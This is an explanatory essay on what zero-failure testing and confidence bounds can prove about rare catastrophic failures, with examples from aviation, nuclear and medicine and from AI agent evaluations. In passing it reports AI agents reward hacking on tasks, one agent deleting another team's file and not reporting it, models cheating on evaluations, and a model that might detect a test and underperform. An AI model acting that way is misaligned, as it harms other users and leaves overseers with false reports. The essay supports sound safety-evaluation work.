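# What confidence bounds on failure rates can and cannot say about rare catastrophes

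## What a confidence bound on a failure rate says

A confidence bound on a failure rate is an upper limit that a statistician computes from test results. Testers run a system many times and count the failures, and the statistician reports something like "with 95% confidence, this system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses". Engineers make and demand such statements about safety-critical equipment and software. AI evaluators have begun to publish measured failure rates for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out whole tasks on their own. A confidence bound has an exact meaning, but it is easy to read too much into it, and doing so matters most when the feared failure is very rare and very bad.

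Suppose an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks with no serious failure. The standard formula for a zero-failure test (one in which nobody observed a failure) gives a 95% upper bound of just under 1 in 1,000 on the agent's rate of serious failure. Its owner then puts it to work on 10 million real tasks, more than 3,000 times as many as in the test.

### Trials, rates and conditions of use

A trial is one use of the system that can succeed or fail, which here means one task. For a car, a trial might be one mile of driving, and for a reactor's emergency shut-down system, it might be one occasion when the system is required to act. The failure rate is the probability that one trial fails or, for a system in continuous use, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile.

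A failure rate can change by many orders of magnitude depending on what counts as a trial. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a control program that reads ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the same requirement is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A rate is close to meaningless without its unit, and the right unit depends on what the system does. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest measuring failures of an aircraft's flight controls per flight rather than per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

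A measured failure rate also depends on what testers count as a failure and whether they notice it. To count how often AI models broke the rules of its evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor, itself a language model, that read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged cheating. Because the monitor could miss cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates. Similarly, the testers recognised no serious failure in the 3,000 clean tasks, but they may have missed some.

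Software can be given a failure probability because its inputs are unpredictable, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are present from the first day, so in that sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. (AI agents usually add some randomness of their own, because a model's output depends partly on chance.) Butler and Finelli therefore treat each input as a coin toss with the same small probability *p* of failure.

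Statisticians call such trials i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed. Independence means that a failure on one task doesn't change the probability of a failure on the next. Identical distribution means that *p* is the same for every task. Butler and Finelli note that if *p* changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

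The distribution that matters is the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The bound applies to whatever collection of work the testers randomly drew the 3,000 tasks from, which may be tidier than the work the agent will actually do.

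The bound does not depend on exposure, which is the total number of trials over which the deployed system can fail, here 10 million. It would still be just under 1 in 1,000 for an agent with only ten real tasks to do.

### What the 95% refers to

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* starts from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which an X% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has an X% probability of covering the true value, whatever that value is. An upper bound is a one-sided interval that runs from zero to the bound. The 95% is therefore a property of the procedure. Once the testers have their 3,000 results, the interval is fixed, and the agent's true rate is either inside it or not.

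If a laboratory tests 1,000 agents on 3,000 tasks each, and every agent has a true serious-failure rate of 1 in 900, about 36 agents will, by luck, finish without a failure. Each of those 36 gets an upper bound of just under 1 in 1,000, which is wrong because the true rate is higher. The other 964 or so agents fail at least once, and their bounds, which are about 1 in 630 or higher, are all correct. The procedure works as advertised, since about 96% of its bounds are true, but the bound is false for every agent that had no failures.

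If the laboratory instead builds 1,000 agents with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, nearly all of them pass without a failure, and every bound is correct. So the probability that a particular agent with no failures has a true rate below 1 in 1,000 depends on what sort of agents the laboratory tends to build, which the 3,000 test results don't show. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that assigning a 95% probability to the interval containing the truth requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown value before seeing the data. It adds that even the long-run 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. For the agent, these include i.i.d. trials and test tasks that match the operational profile.

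*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including experienced, well-educated people.

The bound is still useful because, if the assumptions hold, a test with no failures practically rules out very unreliable agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100, for example, would have less than one chance in ten trillion of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. The test is less able to rule out agents whose true rates are closer to the bound, and it can barely distinguish between agents whose rates are below it.

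### Four claims that people confuse

Someone who hears "95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" may come away believing any of these:

1. The failure rate is below some number *p*.
2. The expected harm is below some amount *h*.
3. No failure will occur during a stated period of use.
4. Failure is impossible.

A 95% confidence bound on a failure rate directly supports only a claim about that rate, and the 95% describes how reliably the procedure produces correct bounds. Any other conclusion needs more premises, some of which are hard to establish.

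Expected harm is the average loss per trial, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. If no serious failure of the agent can cost more than $1 million, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 keeps the expected harm from serious failures below $1,000 per task. But that limit depends on the $1 million ceiling as much as on the failure rate, and the ceiling did not come from the test. Without a ceiling, the same failure rate is consistent with an agent that occasionally loses a day's work or one that occasionally ruins its owner. The problem is worst when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest ones, though rare, make up much or most of the total.

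The claim that no failure will occur during the 10 million tasks is far stronger than the bound. If the agent's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But even an agent with a true rate of 1 in a million, a thousandth of the bound, would fail about ten times on average over the 10 million tasks. That agent would have a 99.7% chance of passing the 3,000-task test. The owner may accept this if a serious failure only costs money. If one is an irreversible disaster, the owner most needs to know whether any will occur, and the test does not establish that.

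No finite run of successes can establish that a failure is impossible. Impossibility means a failure rate of exactly zero, and some positive rate is always small enough to make the same run likely. A claim of impossibility has to rest on how the system works, for instance on a proof that the program is correct or on a physical barrier that rules the event out.

### A target from civil aviation

Real targets for rare catastrophes are far lower than 1 in 1,000. The best known comes from civil aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers of transport airplanes to make any catastrophic failure condition "extremely improbable". A condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths (in practice, two or more), usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, translates "extremely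 improbable" into an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. It allows higher rates for less severe conditions, about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for those classed as hazardous and 10⁻⁵ for those classed as major.

The one-in-a-billion target dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. The regulator then assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole airplane.

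This rule contains several of the four claims. The number is a claim about a rate, but the FAA also describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type, which comes close to a claim that no failure will occur. Littlewood and Strigini connect the two by calculating that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. They think this is reasonable because the system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft. The calculation also shows how loose the phrase "not anticipated" is. If an airplane had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, the same fleet would suffer about ten of these failures on average.

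The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The agency states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

The 10⁻⁹ figure is a target, not a confidence bound like the agent's 1 in 1,000. Engineers assess designs against it largely by analysis, working out which combinations of failures would bring the airplane down and how probable those combinations are. The FAA concedes that component failure data are not typically precise enough for accurate estimates, and it may accept a result up to three times the target as still "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The version of the target that Littlewood and Strigini discuss excluded software faults.

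### Published rates for AI agents

Measured rates for AI agents are at the other end of the scale. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without properly doing the job, which developers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was told to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

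A model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. These are estimates from modest samples, not upper bounds. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of the test five times, and that the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A cautious buyer who wanted an upper bound for that model would have to use 7.8%, nearly twice the published rate.

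The rates of 0.8% and 62.8% are about 8 million and 630 million times the aviation target, but these ratios don't show that agents are that much more dangerous than airliners. A deleted file is a different kind of harm from a crash, and the agent rates are per test run rather than per flight hour. Gray Swan also observed agents in scenarios that its own researchers wrote, and its average gives no extra weight to the situations that come up most often in real use. Estimating a rate of catastrophe from a cheating rate would require knowing what share of the cheating could end in catastrophe, which the published percentages do not include.

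The agent with 3,000 clean tasks has a bound of 1 in 1,000. That is an eighth of the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table and, if each task takes about an hour, a million times the aviation target. This may be low enough if the worst the agent can do is delete a file. But if a failure could kill people, the aviation target is the fairer comparison, and the owner would need far more evidence than 3,000 tasks can give.

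## How much testing without failures proves

The bound on the agent's failure rate comes from a short calculation. If the trials are i.i.d. and the agent fails each task with probability *p*, it completes one task with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

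(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely, so the statistician rules those rates out and reports the solution as the 95% upper bound. For 3,000 tasks, the bound is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,002.

### The rule of three

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

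*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) revisits one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, in which none of 167 patients had a reaction and the known risk was 1.5 per 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or about 18 per 1,000, which is 12 times the known risk. At the known risk, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time, so doctors could learn very little from seeing none.

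Surgeons have made bolder claims on similar evidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such study.

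The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Drug regulators tell companies to use 3/*n* when they assign a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. A small trial in which no one had the side effect gives a high bound, however rare the side effect is.

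### Rarity costs more than confidence

For 99% confidence, the statistician replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and the bound becomes about 4.6/*n*. For 99.9% it is about 6.9/*n*. The number of clean trials that a tester needs follows directly:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
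| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 690,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 69 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 690 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

Ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many, because the number of trials grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. A developer with 6,900 tasks and no failures can use the same evidence to claim 99.9% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, or 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 2,300. Because a high confidence level takes relatively few extra trials, it tells a buyer little about whether the failure rate is low enough.

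*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same multiples for IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard's strictest level for a system in continuous use requires fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

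A system is likely to pass such a test only if its true failure rate is much lower than the rate being claimed. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

### When the test finds a failure

The same reasoning works when the test is not clean. Statisticians use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934: they look for the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. After one failure, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, and after two it is about 6.3/*n*. One failure in 3,000 tasks would raise the agent's bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and two would raise it to about 1 in 480. (Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above the upper end, so for a clean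 test it shows about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*.)

A tester can also keep the target and lengthen the test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear power company that volunteered to show, at 99% confidence, that its reactor's software-based protection system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The test would need 4,603 simulated demands if the system never failed, or 6,636 if it failed once. With nine failures it would need nearly 18,800, and the bound would be only about twice the observed failure rate. Statistically, a long test with a few failures can therefore support the same claim as a short test with none, but in practice the regulator would not license a system with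 a known fault.

Readers can calculate a bound only if the developer publishes both the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents on leading AI models and found only one harm measure with both. (Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour.) The measure came from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

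### What weakens the bound

Even if the test tasks are independent draws from real use, several common practices can make the bound weaker evidence than it appears, without changing the published number.

One way to get a false bound is to repeat the test until it comes out clean. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass a 4,603-demand test if testers run it often enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 900 rarely completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, but a developer who tries ten times has a 30% chance of at least one clean run and could report only that one.

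Extending a disappointing test has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is just above 1 in 1,000. Testers extend the test to about 4,700 tasks if they see one failure and to about 6,300 if they see two, stopping as soon as the Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 1 in 1,000. Their chance of reporting this false bound is 5% without extensions, about 7.6% if they allow one extension and about 9.4% if they allow two.

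The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. Another is to use the bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026), which is designed to hold at every sample size at once, so that the tester may stop at any time. After *n* trials with no failure, and at 95% confidence, it equals the square root of ln(40 log₂(2*n*))/(2*n*). For 3,000 clean trials the bound is about 1 in 31, some 32 times the one given by the rule of three. Much of the difference comes from the general-purpose inequality behind the formula, which ignores how rare the failures are, and other methods give tighter bounds.

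Testing for many kinds of harm raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. If a laboratory tests 20 categories, each with its own prompts, and reports a 95% bound for each, that chance can be as high as 64%. The laboratory can correct for this by using 99.75% confidence for each category, which takes about twice as many prompts. If the testers instead score the same 3,000 tasks for all 20 harms and find none, they need no correction, because the rate of all the harms combined is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and no single category can have a higher rate than the total. Adding up 20 separate bounds would give a combined figure of 1 in 50, which is 20 times higher than necessary. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining rule-of-three figures gives an even more pessimistic result.

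If a judge misses some failures, the bound on the true failure rate is the bound on noticed failures divided by the share the judge catches. Suppose 3,000 tasks without an alarm show that the rate of noticed serious failures is below 1 in 1,000. If the judge catches half of all serious failures, the bound on the true rate is 1 in 500, and if it catches one in ten, the bound is 1 in 100. Ladkin's conditions for using these statistics include perfect detection of failures, even those masked by another fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises reviewers of medical evidence to interpret a count of zero only after asking how thoroughly investigators looked. Testers can estimate the share of failures a judge catches by giving it known examples, but the share may be lower for kinds of failure that nobody thought to include.

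Finally, the developer may change the system after the test. At the nuclear company, engineers would have had to repair any fault that the test revealed, and the regulator suggested putting the repaired system through the original test again. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failure. Their alternative starts from a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, and it does not assume that the repair made the system more reliable. If the system failed on the 1,000th demand, it would then need to handle 5,635 further demands without failure, more than in the original test. If it failed on the 4,602nd, just before passing, it would need only 2,033. They prefer to state the requirement as a probability of getting through a given number of future demands without failure, because the retest is then always longer than the original.

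Both calculations still assume that the repair did not make the system worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that this assumption is not conservative enough, since a botched repair can raise the failure rate without limit. An AI developer who retrains a model or connects it to a new tool has the same problem, because the 3,000 tasks completed without failure strictly give a bound only for the old version.

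### Testing for one failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test their control system against its target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a system that just meets the target runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once. They would expect the first failure after about 114,000 years with 10 copies, and after 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that testers of these expensive systems can rarely afford more than 10 copies.

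Even 114 years would not be enough, because a single failure is weak evidence. If testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the target and stop at the first failure, they also run a more than 50% risk of accepting a system that is ten times worse. To cut that risk to about 1%, they have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A zero-failure test also takes 342 years, because the rule of three requires 30 billion hours without a failure.

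Testing takes less time when a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run them quickly. If a program receives one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. Flight controls do not benefit, because they process at least ten inputs a second.

AI agents are easier to test than flight controls, since developers can run many copies on ordinary data-centre hardware. At ten minutes a task, 10,000 copies would finish 3 million tasks in about two days, enough for a bound of 1 in a million. A bound of 1 in a billion would require 3 billion tasks, which would take the same copies nearly six years and, at a dollar each, cost $3 billion. The testers would also need billions of realistic tasks and a reliable way to tell whether each one had gone well. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answers often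 takes much longer than producing them.

### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

Engineers usually test a program, repair the faults they find and test it again, and the program improves. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is, so in principle they could support a strong claim without a full-length test of that version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. The logarithm of its failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as bugs were removed. If the line continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that bug alone would take some 340,000 years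 at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the assumption that a line fitted to a handful of points holds for another 11 orders of magnitude.

Debugging has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that engineers remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, because those tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

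### What a clean record predicts

To calculate the probability that a system will keep working, which a confidence bound does not give, Littlewood and Strigini have to choose a prior. They try to represent an observer who knows nothing beforehand by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the test has run. A system with rate λ survives another *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

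P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without a failure. The observer can assign a high probability of survival only to periods much shorter than the one already observed. In the nuclear example, Littlewood and Wright find that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures.

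The exact figure of 50% depends on a prior that Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. Statisticians have no agreed way to represent ignorance, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when nobody has seen a failure. Weighting each rate λ by 1/√λ, another common choice, raises the chance of surviving a second period of equal length from 50% to 71%. Weighting by 1/λ gives no usable prediction.

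These differences are small compared with the gap that worries Littlewood and Strigini. With the 1/√λ prior, the observer would still need 333 million failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion without a failure. Only a strong, well-founded belief in the system before the test could close that gap.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur instead measures the evidence by comparing two specific hypotheses. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and testers run 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench. The chance of seeing no harmful outputs is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Dividing 59 by 77 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

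That is a small change for a test whose result the developer might announce as "no harmful outputs". Halving the odds of the worse hypothesis would take 1,386 prompts without a failure, and cutting them to a tenth would take 4,602. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same reductions would take 138 and 458 prompts. AdvBench is therefore quite informative about common harms, and Kaur argues against critics who dismiss such benchmarks altogether.

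If a harm is rare enough, no feasible benchmark helps. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test and compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. A test with no failures would at least halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, and for a tenfold reduction the higher rate must be above 4.6 in 100,000.

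The boundary depends heavily on the assumed budget, since a developer who can run a million prompts can lower it tenfold. It depends much less on the choice of hypotheses. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the boundary for halving the odds would fall only to about 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that the rate of any particular harm is below the boundary, because the true rates for the most dangerous categories, such as help with biological weapons, are largely unmeasured.

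### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also compares how strong a clean result and a single failure are as evidence. With 520 prompts and two possible failure rates that differ by a factor of two, they are equally strong when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000. A failure is stronger evidence when the higher rate is below that, and a clean result is stronger when it is above. For example, when the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, a single failure nearly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

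A test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one failure that points the other way only when the worse rate is between 1.33 and about 2.7 in 1,000. Above that range, one failure in 520 prompts is few enough, compared with what the worse rate predicts, to favour the safer hypothesis too. This is the case at 1 in 100, where a test with no failures has its largest advantage in absolute terms.

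When one of the rates being compared is only twice the other, a single failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate. If the question were whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, one failure in 520 prompts would multiply the odds of the higher rate by nearly 600, while 520 prompts without a failure would reduce them by less than half. This wider comparison seems closer to what a decision-maker wants to know about a catastrophic failure that is supposed to be almost impossible.

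### Eight test suites

Kaur applied the calculations to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. On seven of them, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None of the eight is large enough to bring that chance below 5% for a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Such a model would pass AdvBench cleanly 59% of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, a suite would need about 300,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%.

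Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. If a new model cuts the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These results describe the sizes of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them by running models on the suites. Two of the eight suites do not test for provoked harm. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points and includes the two suites because developers cite them in support of the same sort of safety claim. The arithmetic on sample size holds for any suite, but a clean score on SafetyBench would be little evidence of whether an attacker could get dangerous help from the model.

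### Skilled attackers

A good attacker can find rare failures much more efficiently than a fixed list of prompts can. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

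The evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the difference between the two success rates. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones is nearly useless as a test of safety, although its attack success rate looks just as good. Five failed campaigns of this kind are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the first kind.

Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the method, and estimating real ones is difficult. To measure the first rate, testers need a model known to have the dangerous ability, and they have to assume that it responds to attack much as the new model would. To measure the second, they need a model already known to be acceptable. A model that detects the test and performs below its ability would make the campaign look more informative than it is. The way trials are counted also changes, because an expert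 who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or a fresh random seed.

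## From a rate per use to the chance of one catastrophe

An owner who plans to give the agent 10 million tasks wants to know the chance of at least one irreversible failure. That chance depends on the number of tasks as well as the failure rate.

### At least one failure in *m* uses

If the agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

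1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

For small *p*, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*mp*), where *mp* is the expected number of failures. Butler and Finelli use this approximation to convert a failure probability per mission into one per input.

| Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of failures is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure, and people often use the two interchangeably. The difference grows as the expected number approaches one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. They correctly expect an average of one harmful output a day, but their formula also gives the chance of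 at least one as 1, when it is 63%. The error hardly affects their argument, because the chance over a week is 99.9%.

The expected number of failures is also an upper bound on the chance of at least one, even if the failures are not independent. When copies of a system tend to fail together, the same expected number of failures is concentrated in fewer, larger clusters, so the chance of at least one failure is lower than if the copies failed independently.

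Angell and colleagues also show that models that look safe on a first try can give harmful answers when sampled many times. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. With the randomness in its answers switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes also accumulate over many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests, so very rare harms need a second check.

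### Adding the test result

The 95% bound from *n* clean trials is the rate at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Raising both sides to the power *m*/*n* gives (1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05^(*m*/*n*). A higher rate always means a higher chance of at least one failure, so the upper bound on the rate converts directly into an upper bound on that chance, with the same 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*)

The formula now depends only on how much failure-free testing has been done relative to future use, and no longer on the failure rate.

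| Clean trials per future use (*n*/*m*) | 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 298 | 1% |
| 2,994 | 0.1% |

If a system will be used as many times as it was tested, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure is 95%, which is almost no assurance. If it will be used a hundredth as many times, the bound is about 3%. Keeping the bound below 1% takes roughly 300 failure-free trials for every future use.

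For an owner with only ten tasks, 3,000 clean tests are therefore good evidence, since they put the chance of any serious failure below 1%. For 10 million tasks, the bound on that chance is 100% to more than 4,000 decimal places. The clean test can't rule out 10,000 serious failures, or any smaller number, though it gives no reason to predict 10,000. The testers would need about 3 billion clean tasks to bring the bound below 1%.

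A statement such as "95% confidence that the chance of a failure is below 1%" contains two different probabilities. The 1% is an upper limit on the chance that the agent fails in its future tasks, and the 95% is how often the testers' method would give a correct limit if they repeated it with new random samples.

### Where a single failure would fall

A simpler argument does without the failure rate altogether. Put the *n* tests and the *m* future tasks into one list and suppose that exactly one task on it ends in disaster. If the trials are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the list is equally likely, the disaster could be at any position with equal probability. The tests then miss it with probability

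*m* / (*n* + *m*)

If a single disaster is equally likely to occur in any of 3,000 tests or 10 million future tasks, there is about a 99.97% chance that it will not occur during testing.

This is the probability of missing a disaster if the list contains one, which it may not. *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk* (Coolen, 2011) allows for this by giving a range instead of a single probability. After *n* clean trials, Coolen's formulas put the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* trials between zero and *m*/(*n* + *m*). The lower end is zero because a clean record contains no evidence that the system can fail. The gap between the upper end and 100% measures the evidence that the system will get through all *m* trials without failing, and this gap shrinks as *m* grows. For the agent, the range runs from zero to 99.97%, which gives almost no information.

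If the list contains several disasters, the tests are more likely to catch one. The agent's list would need to contain about 10,000 disasters for 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The confidence bound gave the same figure of about 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, also gives *m*/(*n* + *m*) as the chance of a failure. *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) derives it from a prior equivalent to having already seen one failure and no successes. With this prior, a tester who wants a 95% chance that the next five tasks will all succeed needs 95 clean tests.

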